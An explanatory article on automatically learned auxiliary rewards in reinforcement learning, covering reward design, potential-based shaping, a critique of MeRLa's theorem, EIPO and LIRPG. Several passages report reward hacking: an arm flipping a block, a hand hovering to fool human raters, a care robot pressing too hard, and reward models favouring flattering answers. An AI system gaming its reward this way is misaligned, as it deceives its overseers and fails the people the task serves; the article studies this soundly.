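# Automatically learned auxiliary rewards, and who checks that they match what was intended

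## What is an auxiliary reward, and why let a machine learn it?

An auxiliary reward is an extra signal that designers add during reinforcement learning to help a program learn a task. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In chess or Go the rules supply an obvious reward, a win or a loss, and an Atari game has its score. For most other tasks somebody has to invent the reward, and with the simplest choice, the agent often learns too slowly to be useful. Designers usually address this with auxiliary rewards, which people have mostly written by hand, but a growing body of research has a machine find them instead.

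### A robot arm and a cube

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a cube from a table. Its controller reads the joint angles and the cube's position from sensors twenty times a second, and issues a motor command each time. The rule that turns readings into commands is the *policy*. It is usually a neural network, and training changes it. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start to a time limit.

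Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the reward added up over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, write the return of an episode of $T$ steps as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number that is usually a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. For the arm, 100 steps is five seconds, so discounting favours a policy that lifts the cube soon over one that dawdles. The sum matters more than it may seem. The agent does not seek the best moment but the largest total, and a small reward that it can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that it can collect once.

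The simulator robosuite, which researchers use to train robot arms, includes this task and offers two rewards for it. One gives 2.25 points if the arm has lifted the cube and nothing otherwise. This kind of reward, called sparse, is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. Suppose this lifts the cube in one episode out of a thousand. Episodes last 1,000 steps by default, so the agent takes about a million steps with zero reward before it first lifts the cube. These rewards don't distinguish a near miss from a motion far from the cube.

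The other reward divides the 2.25 points into up to 1 for bringing the gripper close to the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. The return therefore starts to rise as soon as the arm drifts towards the cube. The rewards for reaching and grasping are auxiliary rewards of a kind called *shaping rewards*, which give credit for intermediate progress. Other auxiliary rewards do not, such as the common bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Many papers, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, call the part that defines the task "extrinsic" reward and the part that helps the agent learn "intrinsic" reward.

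With the auxiliary reward, an arm that grips the cube but never lifts it can now earn 1.25 of the 2.25 possible points at every step, more than half the maximum, even though it fails the task.

### Three levels and two gaps

People call several things the "goal" of such a robot. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write rewards, uses a version of the cube task where the intended goal is to pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The *measured objective* is the score used to judge a trained policy. In the cube example, it is the share of test episodes with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. Papers also call this score fitness, task reward or extrinsic reward. The *training reward*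 is the signal the agent learns from, which in this example is the sum of three terms for reaching, lifting and holding.

A policy can do well on the training reward and badly on the measured objective, as the arm that grips but never lifts would. A machine can test for this gap by training a policy on the reward, running it for some episodes and counting the holds. It then alters the reward and starts again. This process is an *outer loop* around ordinary training. Once the score exists, the loop can run without human attention, though it takes computing time.

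The measured objective can still differ from the intended goal. A count of two-second holds is the same whether the arm moves smoothly or jerks all the way up, and the paper gives the example of a successful hold that a human rater marks two out of five because of the jerking. The outer loop cannot find this fault, however long it searches, because it uses only the count. The paper also reports a more serious case, in which a simulated care robot was trained to scratch a patient's itch. The robot earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

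A designer can add a limit on force to the score, and the outer loop will apply it from then on. But someone first has to notice the force being used and decide that it is a problem.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the outer loop its mathematical form. They came to it from biology. Animals that leave more offspring pass on their traits, yet no animal learns from a running count of its descendants. It learns from hunger, thirst, pain and curiosity. The reward that drives learning and the fitness that decides success are therefore two different functions, and one can ask which reward serves a given fitness best. In notation that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted to rewards written as code, the problem is to find

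$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

In the formula, $R$ is one candidate reward function, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all candidates. $M$ is the environment, which consists of the possible situations, the available actions, and the way each action leads from one situation to the next. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure, which takes a reward, trains an agent on it in $M$ and returns a policy. $F$ turns that policy into a number, the measured objective. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this number over training runs, since training involves chance and two runs on the same reward rarely produce the same policy. The $\arg\max$ selects the candidate with the highest average. In the 2009 version, the average also covers a range of environments, and $F$ scores the agent's whole lifetime, including the early stages of learning, whereas Ma and colleagues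 score the policy that training produces.

The formula does not require $R$ to resemble $F$. A reward is good if training on it produces a high score, even if it looks like an odd description of the task. The intended goal does not appear in the formula, because the formula takes $F$ as given.

Singh and colleagues tried this out in a six-by-six grid world, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between agents but stay fixed for each agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat and drink. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger, so drinking does not directly add to it.

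The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the return the agent can expect from each action in each situation. A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of these reward functions by brute force.

The obvious candidate copies the fitness: a positive reward for being free of hunger, zero for everything else. It did very badly. Their suggested reason is that this reward can never be negative. The agent's estimates start near zero, so when ordinary steps cost a little, actions it has already tried sink below actions it has not, and it explores. Adding a penalty for hunger restored that effect. But many rewards that also depended on thirst beat even the best of those that looked at hunger alone, and the winner was this one:

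| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference in the top row, 0.04, is in effect a penalty for thirst, even though thirst doesn't count toward fitness. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward contained such a penalty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that did better than none. Some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agents kept drinking and rarely ate.

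The best reward can differ from what the designer is counting because the agent has limited time to learn. Given unlimited time, Q-learning on a plain hunger reward would eventually discover that water makes eating possible. A life of 75,000 steps is too short for that, and the thirst penalty supplies part of what the agent would otherwise have to discover.

Other limits do not go away with time. In a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) put a simulated bird in a world of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. The bird could not see the worm until it stood on the same square, and each time it ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. It planned with a model that made predictions from the current observation alone, so the model kept predicting food where the bird had found it before. Rewarded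 only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward in the search gave much more weight to actions the bird had not taken recently than to eating (0.989 against 0.147), and a bird with that reward ate 408.7. Potential-based shaping, a restricted way of adding reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, could not have helped the bird rewarded only for eating, because the best policy under its faulty model was the one that got stuck.

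Both worlds are tiny, and their designers chose them to make the point, but the argument also applies beyond them. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, observe that every practical agent has limited memory, computation or data, and that a well-chosen auxiliary reward can partly compensate.

The best reward therefore depends on both the task and the learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) returned to the hungry-thirsty world and ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with each. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order. For 107 rewards ranked with two widely used deep learning algorithms, PPO and DDQN, the correlation was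 −0.04. A reward tuned for one algorithm may be a poor one for another.

### Why hand the job to a machine

Hardly anyone follows the standard textbook advice, quoted by Booth and colleagues, that a reward should express what the agent is to achieve and not how. Of the 24 expert practitioners in their survey, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This is already an outer loop, in which a person proposes a reward, trains an agent on it, looks at the result and revises the reward. Researchers call this *iterative reward design* or, informally, "graduate student descent".

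People are not especially good at designing rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to train the best hungry-thirsty agent they could. Although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended in at least some layouts of food and water. The standard for "expert" was loose, since passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough, but most participants were doctoral students, and the environment has only four reward numbers to set.

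Their most common mistake was to grade each state by how good it seemed, forgetting that the agent adds the grades up. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, and never risk the walk to the food.

A machine can try thousands of rewards where a person tries about four, and it can repeat the search whenever the algorithm changes. But automating the search removes a chance for people to notice problems they weren't looking for. A researcher watching a robot arm to see why training has stalled may also notice that it jerks, which a search over scores will not detect.

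Learned rewards come from three sources. The first is judgments: people or other models compare or grade examples of behaviour, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict their verdicts. The second is the agent's own progress. The 2018 method of Zheng and colleagues adjusts an auxiliary reward during training so that the agent earns more of the main reward, and other methods use evolutionary algorithms to find rewards. The third is a language model that writes the reward as program code and revises it after receiving a report on how training went. Ma and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on 29 simulated robot tasks. Measured by the score that came with each task, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. Methods that learn from progress need such a score, as do most methods that write code. Judgments can be used instead when nobody knows how to write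 one.

Any reward, whatever its source, is open to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training reward without achieving the intended goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to flip the red block over instead. An outer-loop score that checked whether the red block was on the blue one would have exposed this. It is harder to see what would have exposed the failure in another of the paper's examples, where human judgments supplied the reward for grasping an object. The simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. More feedback can correct such a reward, as Krakovna and colleagues note, but someone first has to look from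 another angle and see that the hand isn't holding the object.

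## When can a reward be added without changing the best behaviour?

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

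*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), uses a numerical example to illustrate the mistake. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until its total exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each step back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus was added.

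Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this refund into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ then earns, on top of the main reward,

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the other way round. They proved a converse as well: for any addition that lacks this form, one can construct a task in which it changes the best policy. People sometimes read the converse too strongly, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out. Another kind of bonus may do no harm in a particular environment, but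 only the potential form is safe in all of them.

### Why the additions cancel

Take an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, and add up the extra rewards with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last enters this sum twice, and its two terms cancel. For example, the agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on arriving in $s_1$. When it leaves one step later, it loses $\Phi(s_1)$, which is discounted to $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The sum therefore telescopes, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it has not acted yet. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount,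 $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

An example with a key shows the size of the effect. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which pays 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key. But the agent can drop the key and pick it up again every two steps, which is worth

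$$0.2\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \ldots) = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 10$$

The goal is worth less than 1 because the agent needs some steps to reach it. Six pick-ups are worth more than that, so the best policy never leaves the key.

Now let $\Phi$ be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a reward of $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0 = 0.198$, and dropping it gives $0.99 \times 0 - 0.2 = -0.2$. The drop comes a step later, so its reward is discounted to $0.99 \times (-0.2) = -0.198$, and the cycle sums to zero. Holding the key gives a small negative reward of $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.002$ per step.

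The same change would fix the problem of the robot arm that grips the cube and never lifts it. The arm now receives its 1.25 points as a reward at every step. If they were a potential instead, it would gain about 1.24 points once, when it takes hold, and lose 0.0125 at every further step of merely holding on. If the arm held on forever, the losses would exactly cancel the gain.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the discount in $F$ has to match the discount in the return. If a designer instead adds a plain 0.2 for getting the key and subtracts a plain 0.2 for dropping it, the agent gains 0.002 in every cycle. The total over an endless loop is only about 0.1, but a larger bonus would increase it.

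An addition that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can still be useful, because the agent gets some of its reward earlier. It receives 0.198 when it picks up the key, perhaps long before it has found the goal, and the offsetting deductions come later. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding this reward is equivalent to starting the estimates at $\Phi$ instead of zero. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence may not carry over to neural networks. The ideal potential of a state would be the return that the best policy can get from there, because the agent would then only have to compare immediate rewards. But a designer who knew that function would already have solved the task, so in practice people guess. Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, for a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move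 goes the intended way 80% of the time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a guess will help, and a poor potential can slow learning.

### The last state has to count as zero

Many tasks do end, and then the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish. It depends on where the agent finishes, and so on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can change the best behaviour, using an example with two exits. The reward is 0 for entering the first exit and 100 for entering the second. The potential is 1,000 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 0 in the state before them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaped reward is 990 for the first exit and 109.9 for the second, so the agent learns to take the wrong exit. The same happens for any discount factor above about 0.1.

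The remedy is to treat the potential of the last state as zero, whatever the potential function gives for it. The final step then cancels what remains of the earlier extra rewards. In the key example, an agent that enters the goal with the key loses 0.2 on that step, and the extra rewards over the whole episode sum to zero. Grześ had earlier proposed setting only the last shaping reward to zero, but found that this does not work because the states just before the exits can also have different potentials. A time limit also ends an episode, so the state in which time runs out needs a potential of zero in that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

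Setting the final state's potential to zero takes a line of code if the potential is handwritten. A learned potential needs more care, because a network outputs some number for the final state, as it does for every other state. Bahrpeyma warns that the designer has to impose the zero explicitly. The guarantee otherwise holds however wrong the potential is, and even if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on both facts. If the potential does change, the reward added for each move must use the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived.

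### MeRLa: a learned bonus with a claimed guarantee

A guarantee that holds for any potential, good or bad, appeals to anyone who wants a machine to learn the auxiliary reward. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims this guarantee for MeRLa, a method for training language models.

In this kind of training, the policy is a language model that writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a reward model gives the whole response one score. Chu objects that a single fixed reward model gives nearly the same score to answers that differ subtly in quality. MeRLa adds a much smaller network, with fewer than a million parameters. This network takes numerical summaries of the prompt and the response from a frozen copy of the language model and outputs one number. The training reward is the reward model's score plus 0.3 times that number.

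Chu first trains the small network on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 64 auxiliary tasks. The training objective has three terms: one encourages a higher total reward for preferred responses than for rejected ones, another encourages a wide spread of rewards, and the last, which Chu calls the conservation loss, penalises departures from a potential-based form. Chu then freezes the network and trains the language model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

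The language model was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and the figures average three runs. DAPO is a competing training algorithm.

| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | GRPO with MeRLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 84.3% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| MT-Bench, average score | 8.58 | 8.81 | 9.14 |
| MATH, accuracy | 44.5% | 47.8% | 53.4% |
| IFEval, accuracy | 74.8% | 77.3% | 81.2% |

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, so the higher scores may reflect that model's preferences rather than better answers. The gains on MATH and IFEval are better evidence because a program can check the answers. MeRLa also helped when Chu replaced the reward model with stronger ones. It raised the win rate by 4.2 points with a model that scores each step of a solution, and by 3.5 points with an ensemble of five reward models for different qualities.

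According to Chu's Theorem 1, the best policy under the shaped reward is the same as under the reward model alone. The proof expresses the small network's output as a sum of potential differences over the tokens (the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time) in the response. This sum telescopes to a term that depends only on the first and last states. According to the proof, the term therefore does not depend on the policy.

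The conclusion does not follow. With $\gamma = 1$, the sum is

$$\Phi(x, y) - \Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the potential of the prompt before the model has written anything, and $\Phi(x,y)$ is the potential of the finished response. The first state is indeed fixed. The last state is the response itself, and choosing the response is all the policy does. This is Grześ's example with the two exits again, with a different exit for every possible answer.

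Adding the potential can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the reward model gives response A 1.0 and response B 0.9, and the potential of the finished text is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. With MeRLa's weight of 0.3, A's total is $1.0 + 0.3 \times 0 = 1.0$ and B's is $0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.05$. Both totals leave out $-0.3\,\Phi(x)$, which is the same for A and B. Training therefore favours B, although the reward model gives A the higher reward. With these rewards, the order reverses whenever B's potential exceeds A's by more than one third.

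The theorem, which Chu states for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, still fails with discounting. The formula for the shaping term does not discount later tokens, so when $\gamma$ is below 1 the potentials of the intermediate texts no longer cancel, and the sum of the shaping terms depends on them too.

The theorem would hold if the potential of every finished response were set to zero, but the shaping term would then be $-\Phi(x)$ for every response to the prompt. It could not rank one answer above another, and GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, would subtract it out. MeRLa's small network learns by distinguishing preferred from rejected responses to the same prompt, so it can't both score them differently and satisfy the guarantee.

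Chu also checks this empirically. The conservation loss ended at 0.0034, which Chu takes to mean that the network is close to potential-based and that any effect on the ranking is negligible. But with $\gamma = 1$ and a free final potential, any score for a whole response can be written in potential-based form, by setting the potential of the finished text to the score and all other potentials to zero. A network that rewarded only length would therefore pass the check with a loss of zero.

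None of this refutes the benchmark results. The small network probably works as a second reward model whose corrections to the first were mostly good on these benchmarks. Chu also claims that MeRLa cannot lower expected performance, whatever reward it is added to, but without the theorem that claim has no support. If the preference pairs taught the network a bias, the language model would learn to exploit it.

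Errors of this kind have been made before. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward into potential-based form, but in 2022 Paniz Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the best policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts. In more recent work on language models, the theorem in *HarnessMDP* (2026), which is about controlling the software around a language model, correctly sets the final potential to zero, though the paper's experiments use no shaping. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) openly gives up the guarantee. It rewards each segment of an attempt for moving closer to a reference solution, and failed attempts keep these rewards as partial credit. That can help a model that rarely succeeds, but it can also change which policy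 is best. If success earns a reward of 1 and getting halfway earns 0.5, a policy that always stops halfway outscores one that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress.

### Constraining the outcome instead

Many useful bonuses do not have the potential form. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places depends on what the agent has already seen, and it can draw the agent away from the task for as long as there is something new to see. Rewards that language models write as code also usually come with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same, and their repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes.

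Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, left the form of the bonus alone and put a condition on the result. The agent may maximise task reward and bonus together, provided that the policy it ends up with earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows that best value in advance, so their method, EIPO, estimates it by training two policies side by side. One learns from the task reward only. The other learns from the mixture

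$$(1 + w)\, r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}}$$

and the method adjusts $w$ as training goes on. When the mixed policy earns less task reward than its partner, $w$ rises and the task counts for more. When it earns more, $w$ falls and the agent is freer to explore.

EIPO was tested on 61 Atari games with a widely used novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND). The agent trains a network to predict the output of a second, random network, and the bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be large in unfamiliar situations. When RND was added the usual way, with a fixed weight, a run with the bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run without it, averaged over the games. With EIPO, the chance was 65%.

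Two games show why a fixed weight does badly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, an agent trained on the score alone averaged 0.2 points, one with plain RND 2,280 and one with EIPO 2,485. In *James Bond*, plain RND distracted the agent and cut the average from 13,416 to 3,972, while EIPO reached 15,352. Tuning the weight separately for a handful of games was not enough to match EIPO, because the best balance also shifts during training. But in *Gopher*, EIPO averaged 4,929, below both the agent without a bonus (5,544) and the one with plain RND (13,036).

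The method has trouble when the bonus and the task conflict strongly. Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus called ICM, which pays the agent for events that it predicts badly. In *Kaboom* the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so dying earned a large bonus, and EIPO reduced the harm without removing it. In the racing game *Enduro* they call the two rewards "steeply misaligned" and report that EIPO did poorly because it could not switch the bonus off completely. This fits the formula, in which the bonus always keeps a weight of 1, so a larger $w$ can outweigh the bonus but never remove it. EIPO did well on *Enduro* when the bonus was RND. The condition is also weak when the task-only policy is poor, because it holds even if both policies are stuck at the same low score.

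Other researchers have tried to make novelty bonuses satisfy the theorem. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts a bonus into potential-based form, in effect by adding it during the episode and subtracting the total on the last step. In a small grid world with a key and a door, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy. In long episodes, the subtraction can become very large because discounting shrinks the last step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, it has to be about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses. According to Bahrpeyma, the earlier corrections of this type did no better on *Montezuma's Revenge* than exploration without shaping. The 2025 successor, ADOPS, did keep the benefit there. It uses the agent's own estimates of each action's value for the task to adjust the bonus so that a worse action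 never looks better than a good one. Its protection therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### The best policy for which reward?

All these methods preserve the best policy for the main reward, whether or not that reward matches the intended goal. If a reward model scores a flattering answer 0.2 above a correct one, a correctly shaped reward preserves that 0.2 advantage. EIPO's condition has the same limit, because it compares policies by their task reward. Chu lists as a limitation that the guarantees assume nobody has corrupted the underlying reward model, but a reward model can also be wrong without tampering.

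Sometimes the designer wants the best policy to change. For example, a potential-based penalty for force would not correct the care robot that pressed too hard on its patient's arm. The robot would lose reward when it pressed down and regain it when it let go, so pressing hard would remain as good a policy as before. A penalty that works has to break the invariance, and the theorem gives no way to decide which additions should.

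## How can a reward be learned from the agent's own progress?

Singh and colleagues could test all 3,240 of their candidate rewards because each consisted of only four numbers. A neural network reward function has thousands of numbers, too many to train an agent for every combination. One family of methods therefore uses calculus to work out how a small change in the reward would change the score of the agent that learns from it, and then adjusts the reward in the direction that raises the score.

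### The gradient through the policy update

LIRPG, the 2018 method of Zheng and colleagues, alternates between changing $\theta$, the numbers that define the policy (usually the weights of a network), and changing $\eta$, the numbers that define the learned reward $r_\eta$.

The policy moves first. A policy-gradient algorithm lets the agent act, and then makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it:

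$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\big(r_i + \lambda\, r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to raise that probability. $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, which includes the main reward $r_i$ plus the learned reward weighted by $\lambda$. The step size is $\alpha$.

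Then the reward moves. Its job is to raise the measured objective $J$, which in LIRPG is the expected return from the main reward alone. $J$ depends on the new policy $\theta'$, and $\theta'$ depends on $\eta$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta'} J$ is an ordinary policy gradient for the main reward, taken at the new policy. The factor $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ measures how the policy update would have differed under a slightly different reward. Neither the old $\theta$ nor the main reward depends on $\eta$, so only the learned part of the return survives:

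$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha \lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The method multiplies the two factors, moves $\eta$ a small step in the resulting direction, and repeats this with the next episode. Strictly, estimating $\nabla_{\theta'} J$ requires a new episode run with the new policy. To avoid running one, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy than under the old one.

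*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) interprets the formula geometrically. On their own, the main reward and the learned reward would push $\theta$ in different directions. The outer step changes the learned reward to align the two pushes better, and the paper's method optimises this alignment directly. The geometric interpretation matches the chain rule exactly only for very small policy steps, because the chain rule uses the main reward's push after the policy has moved.

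### A task with two actions

Suppose an episode has a single step and the agent chooses between actions A and B. It picks A with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and training starts at $\theta = 0$, so both actions are equally likely. The measured reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the learned reward adds $\eta$ for A. The expected training reward is then $\sigma(\theta)(1+\eta)$. The slope of $\sigma$ at zero is 0.25, so one policy step of size 1 gives

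$$\theta' = 0.25\,(1+\eta)$$

With $\eta = 0$ this is $\theta' = 0.25$, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.562. The slope of $\sigma$ at that point is $0.562 \times 0.438 \approx 0.246$. The gradient for $\eta$ is therefore

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = 0.246 \times 0.25 \approx 0.06$$

It is positive, so $\eta$ goes up. If $\eta$ reached 1, the same policy step would take the probability of A to 0.622 instead of 0.562.

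In such a small task, the learned reward only lengthens a step that the agent would have taken anyway. It can help more when the main reward comes late, because the learned reward can come right after the action that mattered.

Now suppose A is an action the designer does not want, in which the simulated hand hovers between the camera and the object, and B is a real grasp. The measured objective gives 1 for a picture that looks like a grasp. Every number above stays the same, including the gradient of 0.06 for $\eta$, so the outer loop strengthens the reward for hovering.

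A correct training reward does not prevent this if the score is wrong. Suppose the main training reward is 1 for the real grasp, but the outer loop still uses the pictures. One policy step now gives $\theta' = 0.25(\eta - 1)$. At $\eta = 0$ the policy moves towards the real grasp. But the gradient for $\eta$ is again 0.06, because the slope of $\sigma$ is the same at −0.25 as at 0.25. The gradient stays positive in every round, so $\eta$ keeps growing. Once it exceeds 1, the learned reward outweighs the correct one and the policy turns towards hovering.

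### The first results with learning agents

According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier gradient methods had adjusted rewards only for agents that planned with a search procedure. To their knowledge, LIRPG was the first to do so for agents that learn. They added it to A2C, then a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and ran it five times on each of 15 Atari games, for 50 million steps per run. The agents with the learned reward scored higher on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them.

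The comparison favored the new method, though. For each game, Zheng and colleagues searched over two extra settings, with up to 24 combinations, and reported the best result, while the plain agent had only its default settings. Scores vary a lot between runs, so the best of many settings would tend to look better even if the learned reward did little. A simpler method, a constant bonus of 0.01 for every step survived, also did better than LIRPG on *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*.

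Zheng and colleagues' test on simulated robots is cleaner, because they did not tune the method for each robot. Five robots had to learn to move, and they received the main reward as a lump sum every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of them and hurt the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. Zheng and colleagues then trained the policy on the learned reward alone. Three of the five robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did better and one did worse. A constant bonus for survival could not have produced these results, because the robots needed information about moving forward, which the learned reward had acquired from the score.

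### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

LIRPG's gradient accounts for only one policy update. A reward that makes the agent explore may lower the score for many episodes before raising it, so it will appear harmful under this gradient.

In their 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues scored the learned reward over a lifetime of many episodes. Each lifetime begins with a new random policy and usually a new task, but the learned reward carries over from the previous lifetime. The policy trains only on the learned reward, and an outer loop adjusts that reward to increase the main reward collected over the whole lifetime. The reward function is a recurrent network that takes in the agent's history so far, so it can reward the same square in one episode and not in the next. Computing an exact gradient would require backpropagating through thousands of policy updates, so the method backpropagates through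 only a few and uses a second network to estimate the main reward from the rest of the lifetime.

The experiments used small grid worlds. In one, a hidden goal stayed in the same place for a life of 200 episodes, then moved for the next life. The learned reward led the agent to explore new places until it found the goal, and to go straight there from then on. Two standard hand-designed novelty bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. In another world, the agent could pick up one of three objects. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with values fixed for each life. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the early episodes, settle on the better one, and avoid B. When the objects were in boxes that required a key, agents trained on the main reward never learned to open any, while those with the learned reward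 came close to the best possible strategy.

The curiosity bonus in these rewards emerged without anyone writing it in, because it raised the lifetime score on the tasks that the outer loop used. It fitted those tasks closely. In a further experiment, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise whichever of the two the agent currently favoured, which helped the agent switch faster. If the swaps had come at irregular times, the same early penalty could only have lowered the agent's score.

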